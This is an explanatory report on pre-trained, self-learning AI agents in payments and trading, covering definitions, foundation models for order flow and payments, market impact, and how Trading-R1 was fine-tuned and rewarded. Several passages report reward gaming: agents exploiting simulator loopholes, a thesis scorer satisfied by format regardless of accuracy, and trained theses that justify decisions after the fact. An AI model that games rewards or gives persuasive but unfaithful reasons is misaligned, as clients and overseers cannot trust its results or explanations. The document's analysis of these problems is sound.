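# Pre-trained self-learning agents in financial operations: how they are adapted, how they fail and how they are overseen

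## What a self-learning financial agent is

A self-learning financial agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step financial work, such as paying invoices or trading shares, and changes its behaviour in response to its results without a person writing each change. Many of these systems start from a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write, summarise and reason about documents. Developers connect the model to software tools, such as a payment system or a broker's order desk, and give it a goal.

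A self-learning financial agent is a type of agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions. *Agentic AI for Financial Applications* (Wu and Lepetit, 2026), a working paper from the asset manager Amundi, describes an agent as a language model with tools that runs in a loop of observing, acting and receiving feedback. An agent can run in this loop for years without learning anything.

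### One cycle of work

Suppose a small wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for $4,180 arrives from a packaging firm. The agent reads it and looks up the matching purchase order, which is for $3,800. The difference is a freight charge that the order does not mention. The agent can pay the invoice, hold it or ask someone. It holds the invoice and asks the purchasing clerk about it. The next day the clerk releases the payment and completes the cycle with feedback, telling the agent that this supplier always bills freight separately.

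A trading agent goes through the same cycle with a portfolio of $100,000. Before the market opens, it reads prices, news and a list of its holdings. A chip maker has reported better earnings than analysts expected, so the agent chooses to put 5% of the portfolio into the company's shares and sends the broker a $5,000 buy order. By the close, the shares have fallen 2% and the position has lost $100.

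The clerk's reply is much more informative than a $100 loss, because it shows which action was right and why. The loss is very weak evidence about the decision, since a good decision can lose money on any one day and a bad one can make money.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Part of the payments agent's policy is in written instructions, such as to hold any invoice that differs from its purchase order by more than 2%. The rest is in the model's parameters, the many numbers set by training. The reward is the number that training is designed to increase. A developer might score the payments agent at plus one for each correct payment and minus fifty for each duplicate. For the trading agent, the obvious choice is profit, usually with a deduction for risk. Training pushes the agent to increase the reward, even if the reward doesn't match what the developer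 intended.

Pre-training is the first, general stage of training on large amounts of data, before the system is given a particular task. It produces a foundation model, which others can put to many uses. Most financial firms use foundation models from outside, with 63% reporting internal workflows that run on them in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's worldwide survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

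Adaptation is any work that fits a pre-trained model to one task before deployment, such as training it further on past invoices or connecting it to an order system. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and receives rewards, and training raises the probability of the actions that led to higher reward. A trading agent might train on thousands of simulated trading days before it trades real money. Reinforcement learning can also continue after deployment.

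### Return, Sharpe ratio, drawdown and backtest

Judging the trading agent takes a few standard measures. Suppose that its $100,000 portfolio goes through the following year.

| Quarter | Return | Value at end | Highest value so far | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10% | $110,000 | $110,000 | 0% |
| 2 | −4% | $105,600 | $110,000 | 4.0% |
| 3 | −4% | $101,376 | $110,000 | 7.8% |
| 4 | +10% | $111,514 | $111,514 | 0% |

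The return is the change in value as a share of the starting value, here 11.5% over the year.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what short-term government debt would have paid) divided by the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely they spread around their average. The average return here is 3% a quarter. With a risk-free rate of 1% a quarter, the excess is 2%. Each of the four returns lies exactly 7 percentage points from the average, so the standard deviation is 7% and the ratio is 2/7, or 0.29. Analysts usually state it per year, which for quarterly figures means multiplying by the square root of four and gives 0.57. (The sample formula, which divides by three instead of four when averaging the squared deviations, gives 0.49.)

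Drawdown is the fall in the portfolio's value from its highest point so far. It reaches 7.8% in the third quarter, more than either quarterly loss, because the two losses came in a row. If the same returns had come in the order +10%, −4%, +10%, −4%, the final value and the Sharpe ratio would be identical, but the drawdown would never exceed 4%. Training on the Sharpe ratio alone would treat the two years as equal, although many clients would prefer the one with the smaller drawdown.

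A backtest runs a trading policy on past market data and records what it would have bought and sold. The table could come from a backtest on last year's prices. The result depends on the developer's assumptions. If the calculation left out trading costs of 1% a quarter, including them would halve the yearly Sharpe ratio to 0.29.

### Three kinds of updating

An agent fixed at deployment keeps the same policy until someone replaces it, so each new invoice from the packaging firm produces the same hold and the same query to the clerk.

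In periodic retraining, the developers collect the clerk's replies over, say, three months, train a new version of the agent on them, test it and release it. The policy may change a lot, but people decide when it changes and can examine the new version before it starts work.

An agent is self-learning only if it updates itself while working, whether it changes its parameters, memory, tools or instructions. For example, it might use a clerk's reply about one freight charge to treat the next one differently, perhaps within the hour. Nobody has tested that version of the agent, because it is so new.

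A change in an agent's behaviour does not show that it has taught itself anything, because people may have given it a new model, tool or prompt. If a bank rents its model from an outside provider, for example, its agent may act differently because the provider has changed the model, even if the bank has changed nothing. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and the June consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists such version changes among the causes of degrading performance. The final October text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), adds that agents can change "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts".

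An adjustment counts as self-learning only if it carries over to later jobs. An agent that tries a second database after the first returns an error has changed its approach, but it has not learned from the error if it begins the next job the same way it began this one. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, similarly uses "self-evolution" for updates that the agent itself manages and that persist from one decision to the next.

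### A frozen model that keeps notes

The wholesaler's agent could also have a model whose parameters never change and a file it can write to. After the clerk's reply, it would add the line "This supplier bills freight separately, so pay if everything else matches the order." The software would include the file in the model's input at the start of each job, so the agent would pay the next month.

The note-taking agent is arguably fixed, because its model is the one the developers tested and deleting the file restores its original behaviour. Wu and Lepetit define adaptability as the capacity to change parameters in response to new information, which would exclude this agent if read strictly. But they do not seem to intend the strict reading, because the methods they list as improving adaptability include ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning, acting and checking the result without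 changing its parameters.

The definition of a policy, however, implies that the agent is self-learning. The agent's action is a = π(o, m), where π is the frozen model, o is what the agent observes and m is the content of its notes. The agent rewrites m after each job based on the feedback, so the same invoice o can lead to a hold in March and a payment in April, although π has not changed. The wholesaler's money depends on the whole rule from invoices to actions, and that rule has changed through the agent's own experience, without anyone writing the change.

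Researchers build such systems deliberately. Wu and Lepetit describe Reflexion, a method in which a language model writes reflections on its own attempts and keeps them as memory so that it can avoid repeating mistakes. Xia and colleagues also treat memory and reflection as ways for a system to make lasting adaptations without changing its architecture.

It is less clear which notes should count as learning. A record that the wholesaler paid invoice 4417 on 3 March also changes a later decision, because the agent will not pay that invoice twice. But any bookkeeping program stores facts like this about the accounts, and the agent had the policy for using them from the start. The freight note is a rule for future invoices. A remark that the packaging firm is generally reliable falls between the two, and no definition will sort every such case. One workable test is to leave the ledger in place,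 delete the agent's notes and rerun a batch of old invoices. If the decisions change, the notes contained something the agent had learned.

### Learning and autonomy

How much a system learns and how much it may do without permission are separate matters. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns around the clock and drafts detection rules to catch them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. In the first six months of the bank's 2026 financial year, fraud losses were more than 20% lower than a year earlier, a fall to which the agent contributed. The bank's defences therefore keep changing with the data, while the agent has no power to put a rule into force. (The case study does not report whether the agent also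 learns from how its approved rules perform, so it is not a confirmed example of self-learning.)

A standing order, by contrast, acts without learning. It pays the rent on the first of every month without needing approval each time. A payments agent that has authority to pay invoices of up to $5,000 but does not learn is much the same, except that it can read the invoices.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked companies that sell AI to the financial sector for the highest level of autonomy that their products allow. For 21% of the 143 vendors, this was making recommendations, with a person making the decision. For 29%, it was human-in-the-loop operation, in which a person approves each action before it takes effect, and for 26%, it was human-on-the-loop operation, in which the product acts while a person can intervene. The remaining 24% offered fully autonomous operation. Among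 vendors that build specifically for finance, 60% offered one of the two more autonomous levels, compared with 44% of general-purpose vendors. The Centre suggests this is because the specialists work on well-defined, repeatable tasks such as sorting alerts, where regulatory rules can be built into the product. Customers may allow a product much less autonomy than its maximum, and the figures don't show whether any of the products learn.

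Learning and autonomy affect each other's risks. A bad note wastes some of the clerk's time if the note-taking agent has to wait for her approval. But if the agent can pay invoices by itself, a fraudster who adds a "freight" line to a copied invoice from the packaging firm may collect the money, and the agent may repeat the mistake many times before anyone checks.

### Where financial firms use agents

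The best available adoption figures come from the same survey, in which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance questioned 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. The Centre defines agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives by carrying out several steps autonomously. By that definition, 52% of the firms were adopting it, with 29% at the pilot stage and 23% beyond it. Adoption was 57% among fintechs (the younger, digital-first firms) and 45% among traditional institutions. In a separate NVIDIA survey, which the Centre cites for comparison, 21% of institutions had agents in production.

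Firms volunteered for the Cambridge survey and rated their own progress, and the Centre warns that those already keen on AI may have been more likely to reply. Small firms make up a large part of the sample, with 37% in the lowest size band of about 50 employees or fewer. The answers are also close to a year old and the field changes quickly, so present use is probably higher.

The survey's figures for particular tasks cover AI of every kind, not only agents. Back-office uses are the most common, with 79% of firms using AI for process automation and 75% for software development, including pilots. The figure for fraud detection is 57%. AI is less common in trading and portfolio work, where 40% of fintechs and 42% of traditional institutions use it.

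Trading firms have long used older kinds of machine learning in algorithmic and high-frequency systems, but the Financial Stability Board found little evidence of generative AI, which produces new text or other content, in fully autonomous trading. Firms were exploring language-model agents that link the steps before a trade, from scanning the news to generating signals and preparing the instructions for execution. The draft's illustrative examples of first agent deployments are more cautious, keeping agents away from financial transactions or accounts during early testing.

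Research prototypes that learn from their results are easy to find. Xia and colleagues mention FinAgent, which feeds market outcomes back into the model's input, and TradingAgents, a team of agents with different roles that updates its memory as it works. How many agents inside financial firms do anything similar is unknown. The 52% includes any agent that works through several steps, whether or not it retains anything between jobs. The nearest figure in the Cambridge survey is the 66 firms, about 19%, that reported using reinforcement learning. This is a poor substitute, because a firm can train a model by reinforcement learning and then freeze it, and an agent that learns through notes doesn't need reinforcement learning. The 52% is not an upper limit either, since a firm with a fraud model that retrains itself every night may have reported it as ordinary machine learning.

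## Pre-training on text, market records and simulated markets

Pre-training gives an agent skills before it has any results of its own to learn from. Those skills depend on the data and on the training objective, which is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. A model trained to predict text can read an invoice, and one trained to predict orders can forecast the next second of trading. Deciding what to buy is a different skill, which developers usually teach with records of actions and their results.

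### Text

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a text of T tokens, training minimises the loss

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the sentence "The company cut its dividend after a weak quarter." If the model gave "quarter" a probability of 60%, its loss on that word is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If it gave only 5%, the loss is 3.00. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to lower the average.

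To reach a low loss on company reports, a model has to learn a good deal of accounting. This is why the wholesaler's payments agent can recognise a freight charge on an invoice layout it has never seen. But the training objective rewards probable text, whether or not it is true, and has no term for profit, so the model can write a persuasive case for a bad trade. Its training text may also have taught it how a share's price later moved, which makes it look skilful in a backtest on those dates.

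In 2023 the data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on financial text from the start. Its researchers assembled about 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text, and used most of the collection. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks and roughly matched them on general ones. But OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger general model, in the same month as BloombergGPT. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* by Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two. On ConvFinQA, a set of conversational questions about company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial contracts.

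General models have improved greatly since then, and a firm can include private documents in their input when a task needs them. Pre-training a financial language model from scratch is therefore hard to justify in 2026. A firm with a large private archive, or one that needs a small model on its own machines, may still benefit from further training an open model on its own text. Specialised pre-training is much easier to justify for data that rarely appears in public text, such as streams of orders and card payments.

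### Orders and payments as sequences

For each share, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the outstanding offers to buy and sell. The mid-price is the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. To train a language-model architecture on order-book activity, developers turn each new order or cancellation into a token.

*TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that J.P. Morgan's researchers trained in this way. One example is an order to sell 750 Apple shares at $182.50, when the mid-price is $182.48 and the previous event came eight seconds earlier. The software sorts each value into a numbered bin and combines the bin numbers like the digits of a single number.

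| Field | Value | Bin | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Add an order | 0 | 8,192 | 0 |
| Side | Sell | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Price against mid-price | +0.011% | 7 | 256 | 1,792 |
| Volume | 750 shares | 7 | 16 | 112 |
| Time since last event | 8 seconds | 11 | 1 | 11 |

The products add up to 6,011, one of 16,384 possible tokens. Measuring the price as a percentage of the mid-price makes orders for Apple comparable with orders for a penny stock, so one model can learn from both. The model also receives context it does not have to predict, including how heavily the share trades and how far its price has moved since the opening.

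From this point, the training objective is the same as for text. TradeFM has 524 million parameters and was trained on 10.7 billion tokens covering more than 9,000 US shares. To simulate a market, the developers had it predict an order, matched that order against a simulated book and fed the new state of the book back to the model. They then compared simulated returns with real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For returns over ten seconds, the distance was 0.013 for TradeFM and 0.039 for a Hawkes process, an older statistical model in which each order makes further orders more likely. The Hawkes process matched the real spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, slightly better. TradeFM also predicted orders in China and Japan, where it had no training data, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

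M3 (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a similar model from a group of Chinese institutes, learned from 31.9 billion order events in 800 Chinese shares. It measures prices against the day's opening price rather than the mid-price, because the mid-price in a simulation depends on the model's own earlier orders, and errors in it would distort later orders. M3 also receives a snapshot of the order book at the start. Its simulated returns matched real ones better than those of two simpler models over 10, 30 and 60 seconds. At two minutes, its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.364, worse than the 0.287 of a model that places orders at random, although M3 still did better on a second distance measure.

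In *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting*, Shabashev (2026) pre-trained a model with 300 million parameters on orders from two crypto exchanges, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) to predict price changes within a second. Its predictions were better than those of older methods, including on assets left out of the fine-tuning. But the predicted moves were smaller than the spread plus fees, so an agent that bought on every forecast of a rise would lose money. Shabashev suggests using the forecasts to time orders that a trader has to place anyway, or to set prices for a firm that earns the spread.

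Payments need a somewhat different design because, as *TransactionGPT* (2025) explains, a card payment is a database row made up mostly of amounts and category codes that have little meaning as language. A model can be trained to predict the next row or to fill in hidden parts of the history. Visa's model, described in *TREASURE* (2025), predicts sixteen attributes of a cardholder's next transaction. According to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, Visa trained on six billion card transactions, while the developers of PRAGMA, a banking model, used the fill-in method on 24 billion events from 26 million customers. Larger models did not do better at every task. For example, PRAGMA's modest gain in detecting recurring payments hardly changed when the model grew a hundredfold, or when its developers added a component pre-trained on text.

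The best evidence that such pre-training helps comes from the payments company Ant International. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model with about 7 billion parameters. In one part of its pre-training, the model receives a customer's payments up to some date and is trained to pick the summary of what that customer did next from among similar candidates. This task needs no fraud labels. The developers then fine-tune the model on confirmed fraud.

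To isolate the effect of pre-training, the researchers chose a business whose payment histories they had left out of the pre-training data. They trained the same architecture for it twice, once from the pre-trained parameters and once from scratch. The pre-trained version scored 34.5% higher on the business's own metric. On two other groups of merchants, the pre-trained version did better with a quarter of the labels than the scratch version did with all of them.

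Ant also ran a live test from June to October 2026 that randomly assigned payments to the new model or one of two older systems. The new model's losses, as a share of payment value, were 37.88% lower than those of the system that relied on decision trees. That reduction also reflects the new model's larger size and richer inputs, so the 34.5% figure is better evidence of the effect of pre-training.

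### Learning from recorded trades

Someone still has to decide how to act on a fraud score or a price forecast. The simplest way to teach a model to make that decision is imitation (also called behaviour cloning). The developer records what an expert saw and did, then trains the model to minimise the average of (a − â)², where a is the expert's trade and â is the model's. If the expert bought 300 shares and the model proposes 200, the squared error is 10,000, whether or not the trade made money.

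Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed record, but it uses the rewards as well, so the model can learn to prefer the decisions that turned out better. The record contains no results for actions that nobody took, so if training overestimates the value of putting the whole portfolio into one share, no new trial will correct the mistake. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) deals with this by lowering the estimated value of actions outside the record. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of those actions and learns only from actions in the record.

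Developers can combine these methods. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), who built the FinRL-Meta library of trading environments, suggest that a hedge fund could first train a model to imitate its private trading data and then improve it by reinforcement learning in a simulated market. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo in a similar way, but a simulated market lacks the exact rules of Go.

### Turning GPT-2 into a trader

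Pre-training on text might also help a model learn trading actions, even when the task involves no text. Yun (2024) tested this in *Pretrained LLM Adapted with LoRA as a Decision Transformer for Offline RL*, using GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A Decision Transformer treats trading as a sequence to continue, much like a sentence.

1. Yun trained five expert agents with five standard reinforcement learning algorithms (A2C, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC). They traded 29 shares from the Dow Jones index in a simulation that covered January 2009 to July 2020.
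2. Each expert then traded through the training period once more while the software recorded what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
3. Yun turned each day into three items: the return-to-go, the market state and the expert's action. The return-to-go is the sum of all rewards still to come. If the last three rewards are 2, −1 and 3, it is 4, then 2, then 3.
4. The model received windows of 20 days, or 60 items. Small new networks converted the numbers into the format that GPT-2 normally uses for words.
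5. Training adjusted the model to reproduce the expert's actions, with the squared error described above. The test ran on the next 335 trading days, up to October 2021.

Yun kept GPT-2's own parameters fixed and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to a large matrix of parameters: W = W₀ + BA, where W₀ is the original matrix and B and A are two thin ones. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. In Yun's setup, B is 768 × 16 and A is 16 × 768, so together they have only 24,576. Across the whole model, Yun trained about 900,000 parameters, equivalent to less than 1% of GPT-2's 124 million.

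Yun compared the model with CQL, IQL and behaviour cloning, each with about the same number of trainable parameters, and with a copy that had random numbers in place of GPT-2's parameters. The table gives the average percentage return over the test period.

| Expert copied | Expert's own return | GPT-2 | Random | CQL | IQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 34.7 | 43.7 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 40.3 | 40.1 |
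| DDPG | 48.4 | 48.0 | 42.9 | 48.7 | 40.5 | 48.5 |
| PPO | 46.1 | 35.0 | 28.8 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 31.2 |
| TD3 | 46.7 | 46.6 | 43.4 | 45.1 | 39.6 | 43.2 |
| SAC | 47.3 | 39.6 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 31.1 | 35.1 |

The GPT-2 version had the highest return of the five learning methods for two of the experts, TD3 and SAC. Its return was higher than the random version's for all five experts, although its Sharpe ratio was slightly lower for A2C (1.76 against 1.80). With PPO, its returns varied so much between training runs that the lead of about six points means little.

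This is weak evidence that knowledge of language helps with trading. The random version was severely handicapped because its random parameters stayed fixed and only the small additions could be trained. A small model trained in full from the start would have been a fairer comparison. The models could also learn little from the return-to-go, because one recording per expert shows only one future for each date. Yun's results table also omits the return from simply holding the shares, and the Dow rose by about 39% over those months, so a return of 40% needed no skill.

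Returns can be misleading, as the A2C row shows. The GPT-2 model earned nine points more than the expert it was copying, but it was trained only to match the expert. The extra return came from copying errors that happened to make money in a rising market.

### When the agent's own orders move prices

Yun's experts and their copies all traded against recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the agent does. In a live market, a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up. This is market impact, and for large orders it follows a fairly regular pattern:

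impact = c × σ × √(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume, σ is the share's daily volatility and c is a constant. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the formula on eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The exponent averaged 0.489 across the heavily traded shares, very close to the one half that a square root implies, and c averaged 0.842.

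Suppose that a share has a daily volume of $1 billion and a volatility of 2%, and that an agent correctly predicts a rise of 0.2%. If impact builds up with the square root as the order fills, the average price paid includes two thirds of the final impact. Leaving aside the cost of selling again, the agent's profit would be:

| Order | Final impact | Profit at recorded prices | Profit after impact |
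|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.17% | $20,000 | about $9,000 |
| $40 million | 0.34% | $80,000 | about −$10,000 |

An agent trained on recorded prices would learn to place the $40 million order because it appears to earn four times as much, even though the order loses money.

How much this matters depends on the size of the order. For the small trading agent's $5,000 order, described earlier, the formula gives a cost of less than 20 cents, and it probably overstates the impact of orders that small. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) defends training on replayed orders when the agent's own orders are too small to change much of what other traders do.

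Replaying every recorded order through a simulated order book is more realistic than using recorded prices alone, because a large order uses up offers in the book. But the later recorded orders still arrive as if the large order had never been placed. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, placed buy orders twice the size of the best available offer in such a replay. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. When they placed a large order in a market of 100 simple simulated traders, who responded to the changed book, the price settled at a new level. An agent trained in the replay could therefore learn to expect prices to return after its orders, which might not happen in a real market. The researchers did not claim that their simulated traders were realistic, and nobody can check the effect of a real order by rerunning the trading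 day without it.

An agent can also exploit mistakes in the simulator. The survey *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) gives the example of a policy that trades at a price nobody could have obtained in real time. The agent cannot tell such a loophole from a real opportunity, since both raise its reward.

Charging agents for their market impact changes what they learn. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) trained agents on Nasdaq 100 shares under two cost rules. One charged a flat 0.1% per trade, and the other charged more for orders that were large relative to the market. An agent trained with the TD3 algorithm and default settings spent $200,000 a day on trading costs under the flat rule and $8,000 under the other, while its return over the test period fell only from 22% to 18%. With tuned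 settings, switching from the flat rule to the other lowered the PPO algorithm's return from 34% to 25% and raised TD3's from 24% to 30%, reversing their ranking. One test period is too short to show which algorithm is better.

A market model such as M3 can simulate the missing reactions of other traders. Zhang and colleagues inserted large orders, split into equal slices, into five-minute simulations. Price impact grew with order size to the power of 0.532 for purchases and 0.524 for sales, close to the square-root pattern. The result is encouraging, but it covers only short simulations and orders of up to about 1% of trading. Even if the average response is realistic, the model may still contain errors that an agent could find and exploit over thousands of training runs. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues propose training agents in TradeFM's simulator but leave this to future work.

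In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, Ma and Huang (2025) train the agent on historical data, but for the worst case within a set of possible price responses to its trades. They skew the set towards higher prices after a purchase and lower prices after a sale. This avoids the need for a detailed simulator, but the developer has to choose the size of the set, and too large a set makes the agent overly cautious.

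### What an agent inherits

Some weaknesses from pre-training stay hidden until the agent is in use, because ordinary tests use data much like the training data. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (Acero, 2026) measured the effect of gaps in the data by training small models on artificial markets with known settings. On new kinds of market, a model trained on only one kind had a loss of 3.57 per token, while a model trained on the same amount of data spread over 256 kinds had a loss of 1.34. The first model typically gave the correct token about a 3% chance, and the second about 26%.

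Real markets are more complicated than Acero's, but the result is a reason to check which market conditions a model was trained on, as well as how much data. TradeFM's training data comes from 2024 and M3's from 2024 and 2025, so neither includes the 2008 financial crisis or the crash of March 2020. TradeFM still performed well in the first nine months of 2025, which were more volatile than its training period. This is reassuring about moderate changes, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform in a crash.

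Gaps can also come from how developers choose their data. Abbade and Costa's training data begins in 2010 but covers companies that were in the Nasdaq 100 in about 2021. Companies that failed or shrank before then are missing, so the agent practised mostly on shares that had done well. In fraud detection, a payment the old system blocked never leads to a chargeback (a refund the customer's bank takes back from the merchant), so the record can't show whether blocking it was right. Ant's live test partly avoided this because for the first eight weeks all three systems only scored payments and blocked none.

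An agent that learns by imitation picks up the habits of the traders it copies. In Yun's study, an expert trained with PPO had a maximum drawdown of 10.96%, and the GPT-2 model that copied it had one of 11.07%. For TD3, the figures were 7.51% and 7.52%. The copies took on almost the same risk as the experts, although nobody had set drawdown as a target. If some of the recorded traders placed and cancelled orders to mislead others, a model trained to predict their next order would learn that pattern too.

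Firms that rely on an outside model, as most in the Cambridge survey do, have even less chance to find such problems in advance. Only a few companies make the strongest models, so one flaw can reach many firms, and agents that share a model may trade alike. The makers of specialised models also withhold details. Han and colleagues do not report their model's detailed architecture or how they built the dataset, and Zhang and colleagues could not compare M3 with TradeFM because J.P. Morgan has not released TradeFM's parameters. A customer can test how such a model behaves, but if the tests reveal a gap in the training data, the customer must either wait for the supplier to fix it or compensate for it during adaptation.

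## Adapting a pre-trained agent to a financial task

A pre-trained model can read an invoice or a company report, but it hasn't learned how a particular firm handles these documents. Developers usually adapt it in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good work, reinforcement learning, and connection to the data and tools it needs. They skip one or two of these stages for some agents.

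### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the desired output, and training raises the probability of that output. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) uses this method to adapt SBERT, a small language model, to sort purchases into bookkeeping categories. The researchers trained only its last few layers and a classifier on top. SBERT's macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common categories equal weight, was then 0.55 higher than that of Qwen3-4B, a much larger general model that had received no examples. SBERT improved substantially on the director's loan account, where the right answer depends more on who paid and whether the purchase was for the business than on what was bought. Qwen3-4B is small by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest general models.

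Good examples of trading decisions are much harder to find, since few professionals publish their reasoning and a profitable trade may have been lucky. In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a way to create such examples. They trained Qwen3-4B to write an investment thesis on a share and end it with one of five recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy.

The training data covers twelve large US companies and two index funds from January 2024 to May 2025. For each asset and trading day, software collected prices, company accounts, news, insiders' trades, analysts' ratings and economic statistics. It then made about 20 versions of that data, varying the selection and order of information so that the model would learn to cope with missing information. This produced about 100,000 examples, but all the versions for one asset and day share the same market outcome. There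 were therefore only about 5,000 outcomes to learn from, and many of those overlapped.

The theses came from other models, in a process that the researchers call reverse reasoning distillation:

1. One of OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3-mini or o4-mini, received the day's data and returned a recommendation. OpenAI does not reveal these models' full reasoning.
2. A second model received the data and the recommendation, and worked out which steps could have led from one to the other.
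3. A cheaper model wrote out each step, and software joined the pieces into one thesis.

The thesis is therefore a plausible argument for a recommendation that already existed. A model trained on such examples learns to write persuasive arguments, which may not be the reasons for its decisions.

Instead of moving on to reinforcement learning, a developer could collect more of the model's attempts and train it on only the best ones. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared the two methods on a version of the same 4-billion-parameter model, using the same prompts and automatic checker. Reinforcement learning scored 10.9 percentage points higher on one set of prompts and 8.4 and 9.2 points higher on two others. Repeating the filtering for three rounds closed only about 30% of the largest gap. The task was artificial counting, with answers a program could check exactly. Trading rewards are far noisier,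 so the advantage may not carry over.

### How Trading-R1 scores a thesis and a trade

Xiao and colleagues trained the model in three rounds, first on structure, then on evidence and finally on the decision. Each round began with supervised fine-tuning, continued with reinforcement learning and ended with more training on the model's own best outputs.

The structure score gives full marks for five to seven sections of analysis and adds credit for headers, bullet points, bold text and tables. The evidence score for each bullet point is

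0.4 × opinion + 0.35 × quote + 0.25 × source

where "opinion" depends mainly on length, with full marks for 15 to 90 words if a quote and a source follow. The other two terms are one if a quote or source is present and zero if not. As printed, the formula does not check whether the quote is accurate or supports the opinion.

A sample thesis on Microsoft shows the consequence. It describes the share's valuation as reasonable and gives earnings of $9 a share, which implies a price-to-earnings ratio of about 47. But the model's own notes list earnings of $3.21 a share for one quarter, which implies nearly $13 a year and a ratio of about 33. The bullet point still has a 17-word opinion, a quote and a source, which is everything the formula rewards.

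To score the decision, the researchers labelled each day using a weighted sum of returns over 3, 7 and 15 days:

S = 0.3 × R₃/σ₃ + 0.5 × R₇/σ₇ + 0.2 × R₁₅/σ₁₅

R is the change in a smoothed price, and σ is its recent volatility, so a 3% rise counts for more in a calm share than in a volatile one. The highest 15% of values were labelled "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", the next 38% "hold", the next 12% "sell" and the lowest 3% "strong sell". Xiao and colleagues describe the returns as forward-looking, but the algorithm in their paper compares each price with an earlier one. If the code does the same, the model was rewarded for naming a trend already visible in its input.

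The table gives the reward for each recommendation, depending on the day's label.

| Recommendation | Strong sell | Sell | Hold | Buy | Strong buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sell | 1.00 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −2.00 | −2.25 |
| Sell | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −2.00 |
| Hold | −1.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Buy | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Strong buy | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

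The researchers wanted to penalise false optimism more than false pessimism, because markets fall faster than they rise. The printed table does the opposite, deducting 2.25 for a "strong sell" on a "strong buy" day and 2.00 for the reverse mistake. The label frequencies add to this bias towards optimism. A model with no information about the day would average a reward of −0.06 by always choosing "buy" and −0.33 by always choosing "hold". The reward therefore favours buying when the evidence is weak, which is easy to mistake for skill in a rising market.

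The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each input, the model writes several theses, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the label is "buy" and four theses recommend buy, strong buy, hold and sell. Their rewards are 1.00, 0.75, −1.00 and −1.50, with a mean of −0.19 and a standard deviation of 1.08. The advantages are 1.10, 0.87, −0.75 and −1.21. Training makes the first two theses more likely, word by word, and the others less likely. It gives every word of a thesis the same credit, including the words of any bad argument that preceded the right answer.

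### What Trading-R1 earned

Xiao and colleagues tested the model on the period from June to August 2024, comparing it with ten general models that received the same kind of input but no training for the task. The table shows percentage returns for some of these models and for two partly trained versions of Trading-R1.

| Model | Nvidia | Apple | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | S&P 500 fund | Average |
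|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | −1.6 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −2.9 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| o4-mini | −1.0 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 7.4 | −2.4 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
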